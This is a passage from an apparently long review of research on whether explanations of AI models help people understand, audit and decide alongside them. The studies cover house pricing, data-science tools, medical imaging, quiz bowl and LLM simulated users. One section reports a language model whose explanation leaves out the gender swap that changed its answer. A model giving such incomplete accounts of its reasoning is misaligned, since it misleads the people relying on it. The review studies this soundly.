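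The researchers also note that they tested only one kind of model and one kind of decision, with lay participants. Open models did have advantages. The researchers found the three-bathroom weakness themselves by reading the multipliers. In a pilot for the third experiment, people who had been using the short, open model made first guesses closer to its predictions for apartments whose prices they had not yet seen, apparently because they had picked up the multipliers.

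### Data scientists who trust the charts

Unlike online workers, who have little reason to study a pricing model closely, data scientists inspect models as part of their job. For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use one of two popular tools. One tool builds a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so a chart can show exactly how the model uses each one. The other, SHAP, explains models too complex to chart by dividing the credit for each prediction among the inputs.

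The data described people and whether they earned more than $50,000 a year, and the researchers had planted faults in it of the kind data scientists meet at work. They replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average. The chart for age then showed a spike at 38 that had nothing to do with how people earn money. Only 4 of the 11 participants questioned it. Another commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". A second planted fault gave federal employees three different job labels, and one person noticed. Ten did realise that a model fitted to data from 1994 might not suit the present.

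On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as finding one. Participants still rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools for reasons unrelated to what the charts showed. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Everyone had access to a tutorial, but few could explain what the scores on the charts meant. For charts of a single prediction, 5.6 percent described the score axis accurately and 54.6 percent did not understand it at all. For charts of the whole model, the figures were 1.9 and 48 percent. About two-thirds still rated the model as ready for use.

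For about half of the respondents, the researchers swapped the input names on the charts so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had not ignored what the charts showed. But they were no less willing to deploy the model, and no less confident in the explanations, even though the fault was in the charts.

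People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. People who were more confident in their reading of the charts also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.49. This is a closer link than Hase and Bansal found between people's ratings of explanations and their ability to predict a model, perhaps because reading a value off a chart is a simpler task that people can judge for themselves. People with the additive model read its charts more accurately than people with SHAP read theirs. However, survey respondents saw only prepared results and could not explore the data, so they could not run the checks a careful analyst would run next.

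### Irrelevant cues that nobody is looking for

Anyone who looked could see the spike at age 38, but a model can rely on something its user has no reason to suspect. For example, an image model might learn to diagnose arthritis from the hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, because one hospital sent most of the arthritis cases. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately built models with this fault so that they would know the right explanation in advance.

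The researchers added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class only. To check that the model had learned the cue, they added it to new images from other classes. They counted the model as relying on the cue if its prediction switched to the cue's class for more than 85 percent of these images. The normal models used for comparison switched on fewer than 10 percent of images for every cue.

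The simplest explanations they tested were heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the output. The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays, the most basic heatmap scored 0.65 when the model relied on the tag and 0.56 when it did not. For photographs of dogs, the scores were 0.71 and 0.76. An engineer who sees the tag light up therefore can't tell whether the model uses it. The heatmaps also did badly with the blurred background, even when it was present in the image.

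Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some were told which irrelevant cues a model might have picked up. Without any explanation, the median rating for a faulty model was 4. Among people who did not know about the cues, it was 3 with each of the three kinds of explanation, which is better but still only the middle of the scale. One of the methods, which lists influential training images, also lowered the rating of normal models to 3.

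Only one group's median fell below the middle, at 2. This group knew about the cues and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, such as "hospital tag". TCAV can only test concepts that someone thinks to name, so it can't reveal a cue that nobody suspects. When Adebayo and colleagues left the cue off the list, the ranking of the remaining concepts did not differ significantly between faulty and normal models.

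*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some of these explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It scores the explanation methods themselves. Both papers can be right, because an explanation may contain a trace of the cue that a person would not recognise. The results from Adebayo and colleagues are consistent with this. On ordinary images without the tag, heatmaps from faulty and normal models were only weakly similar for most methods, so something in them had changed. But an engineer with only one model has no normal version to compare it with.

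### Clinicians and a biased model

If people misjudge these models only because explanations hide the cue, showing it plainly should help. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease was the cause. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, two of the nine cases came without AI, six with an AI model's predictions and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

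Three of the six AI cases came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that focused on low bone density in patients over 80, which is irrelevant to these diagnoses. About half the clinicians also saw explanations, which were images marked up to highlight such irrelevant features.

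On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them. The explanations recovered about 2.3 points of that loss, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. This isn't reliable evidence of a benefit, although the interval includes benefits large enough to undo more than half of the loss.

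Heatmaps can be of little help to experts even when the model is not biased. In an experiment covered by the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 percent accuracy on their own and 87.7 percent with an AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised accuracy to 88.5 percent, which was not a significant further gain. In the JAMA trial, by contrast, the evidence of bias was on the screen, but clinicians as a group did not act on it.

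### Explanations written by language models

A language model can replace the chart with a paragraph that anyone can read, which removes the problem Kaur and colleagues found with unlabelled scores. Readers would probably still trust the explanation too much. Participants in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* felt they understood charts better with an AI-written explanation, and a fluent false sentence has no visible warning sign like an odd spike in a chart.

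Missing cues are still a problem, and may be harder to notice. GPT-5.2 changed its choice between the four men and the four women when the genders were swapped, but its explanation left out whatever caused the change. A heatmap over the same question might at least have marked the word "men". Mayne and colleagues found the omission by asking the swapped question. As with the hospital tag, a user would need to suspect something before thinking to do that.

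Such explanations can still be useful, since Mayne and colleagues found that they usually helped other language models predict the answers. But neither that result nor the ratings of the chart explanations show whether a fluent paragraph makes people miss a model's large mistakes, as the visible equation did with the three-bathroom apartment. A paragraph could distract people from the details of the case in the same way, or it could mention the bathrooms and serve the same purpose as the warning.

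### Attention, faulty explanations and the wrong task

The results of these experiments look similar, but their causes and remedies differ. In the apartment experiments, participants saw the model's actual equation, so the explanation was perfectly accurate. They did better when a warning pointed them to the bathrooms, or when they priced the apartment before seeing the model. Since the equation had not changed, the problem was what people noticed, and a better display could fix it.

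Paying closer attention to the heatmaps of hospital tags would not have helped, because when a heatmap highlights a tag that the model ignores, a careful reader is more certain to conclude wrongly that the model uses it. The remedy is to test the explanation method on models whose faults are already known, as Adebayo and colleagues did, before giving it to anyone.

A mismatch between the explanation and the task is harder to spot, because it can occur even when the explanation is true and the reader is attentive. The price equation shows the clerk how the model arrived at a figure, but whether the figure is right depends on things outside the equation, such as a motorway next door or a bathroom that no buyer wants. Similarly, Kaur and colleagues' charts correctly showed a spike at 38, but the task was to notice that the data were wrong, which required a data scientist to ask why anyone's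 income would jump at that age.

Clinicians in the trial may have overlooked the highlighted bone, or seen it and not known that it was a reason to distrust the diagnosis. Repeating the trial with a written warning, like the one above the three-bathroom apartment, would help distinguish these explanations. If accuracy recovered with a note that only showed where to look, attention was the problem. If it recovered only when the note also explained that bone density is irrelevant to pneumonia, the image had not given clinicians the information they needed.

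## Do explanations help a person and a machine decide better together?

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model wants more correct diagnoses, whether or not its doctors can say how the model works. Researchers can judge an explanation by the same standard. They have a person and a model work on a task together, and measure whether the team makes better decisions with the explanation than without it, and by how much.

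### The four groups

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, call a team's performance complementary when the team does better than either member would alone:

team accuracy > the higher of the person's accuracy and the model's accuracy

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity as a yes-or-no property and adds that a team may settle on an answer that neither member first proposed. Testing for complementarity requires four scores on the same items: the person alone, the model alone, the person with the model's answer, and the person with both the answer and an explanation.

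Suppose the estate agency's clerk has to mark 100 listings as fairly priced or mispriced, and a model marks the same 100 and gets 85 right.

| Who decides | Correct on the 85 listings the model gets right | Correct on the 15 it gets wrong | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk alone | 56 | 9 | 65 |
| Model alone | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| Clerk with the model's answer | 68 | 6 | 74 |
| Clerk with answer and explanation | 77 | 3 | 80 |

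The explanation gain is 6 points, and the clerk scores 15 points higher than she would alone. A study that left out the model's own score would report a success. But the agency would get more correct marks, 85, if it published the model's answers without involving the clerk.

The team's score equals the model's score, minus the right answers the clerk overturns, plus the wrong ones she corrects. The team can therefore beat the model only if she corrects more answers than she wrongly overturns. Without the explanation the team scores 85 − 17 + 6 = 74, and with it 85 − 8 + 3 = 80. The explanation led her to accept the model's answer more often, which helped on most listings but halved the number of mistakes she caught.

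Bansal and colleagues listed eight earlier studies, including the apartment-price experiments, in which explanations had improved people's decisions. In seven of them, the model alone did better than people working with it. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, for example, the simulated AI was right 75 percent of the time, one percentage point more than the people who had its recommendations and explanations. The eighth, which used a quiz game, did not report the model's accuracy on the questions.

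### The quiz matches

In quiz bowl, a trivia contest popular in American schools and colleges, a moderator reads each question word by word, starting with obscure clues and ending with easy ones. A player can press a buzzer to interrupt and answer. A correct answer earns ten points, and interrupting with a wrong answer loses five.

On 30 May 2015, the quiz-bowl program QANTA played four former champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in front of 600 high-school students. Boyd-Graber and his colleagues projected the program's ranked guesses, with a score for each, for everyone to see (*Humans and Computers Working Together to Measure Machine Learning Interpretability*, 2018). QANTA took an early lead. Its opponents then learned to read the scores and tried to answer just before it did. The match ended 200–200 (University of Maryland, *Computer Quiz Bowl System Ties with Team of Top-Ranked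 Humans*, 2015). That October, Ken Jennings, who holds the *Jeopardy!* record for consecutive wins, played QANTA without seeing its scores and lost 300 to 165 (University of Colorado Boulder, *Quiz Bowl robot wins match with Jeopardy champ*).

The two matches are a poor controlled comparison because one had four human players and the other had one. Results also varied by year. *Quizbowl* (2019) reports that a similar system lost 145–345 in 2016 and that a redesigned one won 260–215 in 2017. Still, the champions studied the display without being asked, because predicting the machine's next move was worth points, and this is good evidence that they understood it.

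Boyd-Graber proposed giving the display to the machine's teammates instead. Quiz-bowl statisticians already estimate each player's worth with a regression, an equation fitted to past games that predicts a team's winning margin from its line-up. He suggested entering the program and its display as two extra team members:

winning margin = contributions of the human players + contribution of the program + contribution of the display

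If the fitted contribution of a display were 12 points, a team with it would win by 12 points more, on average, than the same players using the same program without it. The regression separates the value of the machine's answers from the value of how the machine presents them. Boyd-Graber hoped that researchers could then train programs to present their answers more helpfully.

### Novices and experts with a computer teammate

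Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, turned this proposal into an experiment with 160 new questions. They recruited 40 quiz-bowl enthusiasts and 40 novices from Amazon Mechanical Turk, and analysed the answers of 30 from each group. A computer teammate updated its guesses every four words, and the human player decided when to buzz. Three displays could each be on or off, which made eight combinations:

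- a list of the ten best guesses with their scores
- evidence, meaning passages from the documents that had led to the top guess
- highlighting of the words in the question that matched those passages

The program drew a random combination of displays for each question, so each player's answers could be compared across combinations. The model was a simple search engine with a linear scoring rule, so the displays came directly from its calculation rather than approximating it. The regression used the player, the question, the displays and how early the player buzzed to predict whether an answer would be correct.

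Highlighting helped experts most and evidence helped novices most. Having both helped experts further but not novices, perhaps because novices had too much to look at while the question was running. Novices normally buzzed much later than experts, but with the displays they buzzed about as early, though they were still less accurate. Feng and Boyd-Graber concluded that novices trusted the computer too much, whereas experts could ignore its bad suggestions.

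The wording of the evidence made a large difference on some questions. On a question about Thoreau's essay *Civil Disobedience*, three experts who saw a passage about his unpaid poll tax answered correctly before the halfway point. No expert without the passage answered correctly until 72 percent of the way through. On another question, the computer correctly guessed Copernicus, but the passage mentioned that a preface to his book was not by him, and three experts rejected the guess.

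In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. On each part of a bonus question, each team of human players agreed on a first answer, saw answers from two agents with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time, compared with 59.4 percent for an agent picked at random and 81.7 percent for the final answers. The final accuracy was also higher than the 77.6 percent that a team would have scored by always picking the better of its two agents, so the teams achieved complementarity.

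Explanations seem to have played a small part. One of the researchers watched recordings and noted what players relied on when they revised an answer. They relied on agreement between the agents in 54.8 percent of cases, their own knowledge in 35 percent, and an explanation in only 4.4 percent. Players also favoured explanations that quoted the question or shared its wording, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the answer was right. Players abandoned wrong answers more often when explanations cited specific clues, but every suggestion came with an explanation, so there was no comparison group without one. It was easier for people to contribute because the question writers had deliberately targeted known weaknesses of AI and the agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best.

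### More acceptance of right and wrong answers

Bansal and colleagues suspected that people had little room to help in earlier studies because the models were so much more accurate. They therefore chose items on which people and the model did about equally well: 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews to classify as positive or negative, and 20 questions from the entrance test for American law schools. They recruited 1,626 people. Participants had to score above 90 percent to earn a bonus on the reviews, and the model was right 84 percent of the time, so copying it would not earn the bonus.

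The teams achieved complementarity on all three tasks. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time, and people who saw the model's answer and its confidence were right 89 percent of the time. When highlighted words were added to explain the answer, accuracy was 88 percent. Explanations brought no significant improvement over showing the confidence score on any of the tasks, even when a person had written them.

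The average combined two opposite effects. Explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right, but less accurate on beer reviews and law questions when it was wrong, because the explanations persuaded them to accept wrong answers. This didn't happen with book reviews, possibly because most people could see the model's mistakes for themselves. Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining both possible answers whenever the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with the model less often on those items, but their overall accuracy did not improve, because doubting the model's answer didn't tell them which answer was right.

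Explanations written by language models have had mixed results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), they appeared to increase people's reliance on the AI without improving average accuracy, and fewer people outperformed the AI when its explanations were persuasive. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a large benefit on law-school questions. People were right 72.5 percent of the time with a language model's explanations and 48.5 percent with only its answers, while the model alone scored 60 percent. Explanations had a lot of room to help there because people who saw only the answers did worse than the model, whereas in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the comparison group also saw the model's confidence and had already beaten the model.

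### The evidence from many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared results across tasks using Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference. Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to how any one system will perform.

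Whether teams gained or lost depended mainly on which member was better alone. Teams beat both members when the person was better (*g* = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One earlier study in the collection shows this clearly because it used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on each task. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was still below the AI alone. At identifying birds, they scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

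In October 2026, the same three researchers reported in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) on 420 papers about generative AI that AI agents had found, read and coded. Teams again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53) and fell short of the better member (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI's own score, so most of these experiments could not have detected complementarity. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. The researchers call this analysis exploratory. It is also weak evidence of better judgment because, as in the clerk's example, an explanation that merely makes people accept a stronger model will produce the same gain.

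### When the model is much stronger

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76 percent, against 74 percent for physicians without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. To get the highest score, a physician should nearly always have deferred to GPT-4, so an explanation could have helped most by persuading them to defer.

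The room for improvement also shrinks. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, define the opportunity as the share of items on which the model is wrong and the person is right. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe could add only that much to the model's score. For the clerk working alone, the opportunity is 9 listings in 100, so the ceiling is 85 + 9 = 94 percent. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which had over 420 participants, the opportunity was 8.9 percent of items, but the researchers added only 0.4 points to the model's accuracy when they chose between the person's answer and the model's according to confidence.

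Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, did better than the model alone by giving people only the cases where the model was least confident. The task was to check 1,918 AI-written sentences for factual errors. Overall, the model was right 87.7 percent of the time, and individual people 75.1 percent. On the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was lowest, however, the majority vote of several people was right 71.3 percent of the time and the model 60.5 percent. Using the majority vote for those sentences raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, to 89.3 percent.

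They then tried ten kinds of assistance for the people checking sentences. Showing the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence led people to rely on it too much. Showing only the search results and quotations the model had found did not, and the combined accuracy rose to 91.3 percent. As people gained practice, though, the evidence stopped helping, and the versions that pushed them towards a verdict did harm. The researchers also picked the confidence cut-off that worked best on these same sentences, which probably inflates the result.

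Shi and colleagues collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, and chose tasks that models found difficult. The majority vote of three people was right 62.5 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet was right 65.3 percent of the time. Perfectly choosing between the two would have reached 78 percent, 12.7 points above Claude Sonnet alone. The study tested 260 ways of choosing between people and models, with cut-offs tuned on separate items. The best rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two alone.

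People were also worse at catching a model's errors when they had its help. Without help, they were right on 36.7 percent of the items that Sonnet got wrong. When they saw three candidate answers with reasons, this fell to 20.6 percent. When Gemini instead split each task into parts and filled in most of them, overall accuracy rose from 62.5 to 64.5 percent, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. The researchers caution that these comparisons do not establish cause. If the help did cause the drop, it matters most where the law requires a person to catch the model's mistakes, because overall accuracy can rise even as people catch fewer of them.

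People and current models can still do better together than either does alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managed stock with recommendations from a language model and a standard planning algorithm. They did about 10 percent better than the stronger of two alternatives, a person using the algorithm without the language model and the language model using the algorithm without a person.

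### A better team without understanding

If the clerk stopped reading the listings and accepted every answer, her score would rise from 65 to 85, but she would know no more about the model than before. Anything that encouraged her to do this, even a confident but nonsensical explanation, would produce a large explanation gain. The quiz players who relied on agreement between agents used a sensible version of the same shortcut, since they didn't need to know how either agent reached its answer. Feng and Boyd-Graber acknowledge that they could not tell how much of a player's improvement with a display came from using it.

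Training explanations to improve decisions makes this problem more pressing. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) did roughly what Boyd-Graber had hoped for. They asked people to tell posts written by people from posts written by AI, using hints such as "Look for informal emotive language". With hints from leading language models, people were right 51.3 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers then used 21,263 of these decisions to train a model to write hints that led to correct answers. In a randomised experiment with 693 new participants, people given its hints had an estimated accuracy of 63.7 percent, against 55.1 percent for the best of three other training methods.

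The hints never stated a verdict, but the researchers note that the wording of a hint could imply one. A hint about "neatly balanced" phrases suggests a machine, and one about informal language suggests a person. People may have learned what to look for, or they may have picked up which answer the hint implied. Testing people afterwards on new posts without hints would help show which happened.

Researchers can run a similar check on any explanation that comes with a model's answer by adding a group that sees an explanation written for a different item. If that group improves as much as the group with the real explanation, the explanation's content did not matter. Researchers can also ask participants to predict the model's answers to new cases. Someone who has only learned to agree with the model can't do this.

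A joint test can also miss a person's understanding of the model. The clerk may see from the price equation that the model overvalues a flat beside a motorway, but not know how much to take off. Her final price would then be no more accurate than the model's, and the explanation gain would be zero.

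## Can a language model take the person's place in the test?

Testing each kind of explanation on each dataset takes a separate group of people, so comparing six kinds on four datasets takes 24 groups. At 67 people a group and $5 a person, that would cost $8,040 for a single model. Researchers have therefore started to use simulated users, which are language models that take the place of human participants. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran more than 23,000 prompts, each asking for 20 predictions, for about $7. The saving is only worthwhile if the results resemble those from people.

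### From student models to prompts

The first models to take the person's place were trained for the purpose. In Pruthi and colleagues' *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), a student model learns to copy a teacher model's outputs, with or without the teacher's explanations as extra training material. The researchers then test every student without explanations, so the explanations cannot leak the teacher's answers. They measure an explanation's value by how much it improves the student's copying. Explanations written by people helped, and differences between automatic methods were moderately to highly consistent when the researchers varied the set-up.

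Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, trained programs for three uses of explanations and compared their scores with people's. The human scores for forward simulation came from Hase and Bansal. For the other two uses, Chen and colleagues ran their own studies with 20 people per explanation setting, each answering 15 test questions. The programs did better with explanations that people could use than with ones they couldn't. But groups of this size can reliably detect only large differences, of about 16 points if people start at 60 percent and answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1.

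Both approaches need newly trained models for each test, whereas a language model needs only a prompt containing what a participant would see. For the same reason, researchers also use language models to grade descriptions of a network's internal parts.

### What the simulator sees and how it is scored

Poché and colleagues tested explanations of text classifiers, such as one that reads a short biography and names the person's profession. The classifier represents the biography internally as a long list of numbers. A concept-based explanation breaks this list into patterns called concepts and labels each with the words that activate it most. In one example, concept 12 has the words "dentistry", "dentist", "dental", "tooth" and "teeth", and it counts towards the answer "dentist". So does concept 14, whose words are "patel", "bangalore", "delhi", "nagar" and "india". A reader can see from this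 that the classifier associates Indian names and places with dentists, which they could not have guessed from knowing what dentists do.

The fullest version of the prompt has three parts:

1. An introduction describes the task, lists the ten professions, and shows the concepts with the professions they count towards.
2. A learning part shows 20 biographies with the classifier's answer for each and the concepts that contributed to it.
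3. A test part shows 20 new biographies without answers or explanations, and the simulator names a profession for each.

Other versions leave out some or all of the explanations, and some also leave out the learning examples. Plus or minus signs show a concept's importance, because they worked better than numbers in preliminary trials.

The score is the share of test items on which the simulator's answer matches the classifier's:

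simulatability score = number of matches ÷ number of test items

A simulator that matches the classifier on 14 of 20 biographies scores 0.7. Like Hase and Bansal, the researchers chose the items so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A simulator that always named the true profession would therefore score about 0.5.

They ranked the methods by comparing scores only when everything else was identical, including the dataset, the classifier and the simulator. A method earned two points for each win and one for each tie, and its rank depended on how many rivals it matched or beat overall. With GPT-4o-mini as the simulator, non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds up each text by adding patterns, never subtracting them, came first. Sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break another network's activity into many features with few active at once, tied for second with another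 method. Two older methods ranked below having no explanation at all. Non-negative matrix factorisation also came first with two Gemini models.

These rankings depended on hiding the names of the classes. When the prompt used real professions, scores with and without explanations were indistinguishable, and the researchers suspected that GPT-4o-mini was ignoring the concepts and classifying the biographies itself. They therefore ran versions that replaced each profession with an uninformative label, such as "Class_0" for "surgeon". The simulator had to work out what each label meant from the examples and explanations, and the explanations clearly helped. The researchers acknowledge that they have not proved that people would rank the methods the same way.

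### Two shortcuts

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with six datasets and four other simulators, and added explanations that weight individual words and explanations written as sentences. The concept methods ranked in broadly the same order as before, but the simulators could score well without learning how the classifier worked.

In an invented example, a biography reads "She runs a clinic and removes wisdom teeth under anaesthetic." The woman is a surgeon, but the classifier answers "dentist", so a simulator scores only if it also answers "dentist".

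| Prompt | How the simulator can answer | Does it match the classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Names visible, no explanation | Guess "dentist" from the wisdom teeth | Yes |
| Names hidden, no examples or explanation | Pick one of three labels at random | One time in three |
| Names hidden, explanation links Class_1 to "dentist" | Guess "dentist" from the wisdom teeth, then look up its label | Yes |

In the first row, the simulator matches the classifier's mistake because the same words misled both. This happened often. Given only the visible names and a description of the task, simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Half the items were classifier errors, so even a simulator that matched all the classifier's correct answers had to match at least 40 percent of its errors to reach 0.7 (10 + 4 = 14 out of 20).

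Explanations added little. Concept explanations generally raised the scores of three of the four simulators by one to three points. Sentences did not reliably help any of those three, and word weights significantly helped only one. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with most of the explanations.

Explanations with different content could get the same average score. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the main concept for "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty", marked as counting against that answer. Another used "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both methods averaged 0.712 on these biographies.

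The shortcut is clearest with film reviews, where the simulators judged the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. Without learning examples, they gave the review's true sentiment more than 90 percent of the time but matched the classifier only about half the time. Telling simulators to reproduce another classifier's output, even when they disagreed with it, generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most on texts with easily confused labels, such as anger and annoyance, where simulators did less well on their own. Poché and colleagues caution that these results are consistent with a shortcut but do not prove that the simulators ignored the explanations.

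Hiding the class names creates the other shortcut, shown in the table's last row. To expose it, the researchers invented an explanation whose only concepts were the names of the classes, such as "surgeon" for Class_0. It contains nothing about how the classifier decides. With the names visible, it scored 0.002 above no explanation, which was not significant, but with the names hidden, it scored 0.138 above no explanation and 0.022 above the best real method. This is leakage, because the explanation reveals which class each label stands for. Removing class names from the explanations would not fully solve the problem, since words such as "neurosurgery" and "surgical" identify the class just as well. The real methods' scores may therefore partly reflect how clearly their words identify each class.

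People can take these shortcuts too, but the problem is greater with a language model, which can already describe what every profession does and classify most texts without help.

Poché and colleagues recommend several remedies:

- Test on more of the classifier's errors. If 15 of 20 items are errors, always giving the true answer scores 0.25, and a score of 0.7 requires matching at least 9 of the 15 errors.
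- Include the explanation that only names the classes, or a similar baseline. A method that can't beat it may owe its score to leakage.
- Use several simulators, favour stronger ones, and report each one's results separately.
- Repeat the test on enough random samples of texts, and report the size of each difference as well as its statistical significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that a simulator cannot solve from what it already knows.

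Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters (fitted numbers) and did not reason step by step, so larger models might make better use of explanations. But larger models are also better at the underlying task, which leaves less for an explanation to add.

### The same tests with people and simulators

The most direct check is to repeat a study of people with language models as the participants. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a study by Celar and Byrne with seven models. In the study, an app predicted either whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. Some explanations gave the cause of the prediction, and others described what would have changed it. Participants rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted the app's answers in new cases, and reported their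 confidence.

The best two of the seven models matched the original study on 6 of 9 statistical conclusions. This is modest evidence, since a coin toss for each conclusion would match at least six about a quarter of the time, and the researchers tried seven models. The original study may also have been in the models' training data. It is more informative that all the models did best on the conclusions about prediction and worst on those about confidence. Averaging repeated runs usually brought the results closer to people's and never took them further away. The smaller Llama model agreed with people better than the larger one did.

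*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, November 2026) made a larger comparison, adapting five studies of people for 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

| What people did in the original study | What the study compared | Average correlation for the 14 models (95 percent interval) |
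|---|---|---|
| Improved a medical model | Three explanation dashboards | 0.57 (0.21 to 0.64) |
| Learned to judge blood alcohol | Two kinds of explanation and none | 0.71 (0.57 to 0.82) |
| Classified people's incomes | Similar examples, highlighted inputs and no AI | 0.67 (0.44 to 0.80) |
| Rated plans for getting a loan approved | Plans requiring smaller or larger changes | 0.51 (0.48 to 0.54) |
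| Rated film recommendations | Six kinds of explanation | 0.76 (0.71 to 0.77) |

The overall average was 0.65. Individual models ranged from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini, and the newest model was not always the best. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the conditions exactly as people did in the blood-alcohol and income studies, but its correlation for the medical dashboards was −0.50.

These correlations look stronger than they are, because three of the studies ranked only three conditions. The formula for *n* conditions is:

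correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

With three conditions, swapping the top two gives a rank correlation of 1 − 6 × 2 / 24 = 0.5. Three of the six possible orders have a positive correlation with the human order, so a model that ranked the conditions at random would correlate positively with people half the time and match them exactly one time in six. The 14 models are also not 14 independent checks, because they learned from much of the same text.

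The human rankings are uncertain too, but the intervals don't include that uncertainty. In the blood-alcohol study, people scored 63.6 percent with explanations of what would have changed the answer, 61.4 percent with causal explanations and 59.0 percent with neither. A study would need about 7,600 people per group, answering one question each, to reliably detect the 2.2-point gap between the two kinds of explanation. If one person's answers had a correlation of 0.1 with each other, it would need at least 760 people per group, however many questions each person answered. In a smaller study, a second set of people could easily reverse the order.

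Kenny and colleagues also tested their models on classifying biographies but left that result out of the main analysis. The models were so accurate without help that explanations could improve their accuracy only a little. This suggests that using more capable simulators does not remove the first shortcut.

Other researchers have compared simulators with small and unusual groups of people. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) compared language models with 38 people, mainly researchers and students, as judges of explanations. For *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) recruited 28 volunteers from universities, 18 of whom gave themselves the top rating for familiarity with language models. Agreement with such groups would not show that a simulator responds as a nurse or a loan applicant would.

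### Simulated customers

The most detailed comparisons of simulated and real users come from customer service, not from tests of explanations. The two studies below used τ-bench, a set of tasks in which an AI agent helps a customer, for example to change a flight or return a purchase. A language model normally plays the customer.

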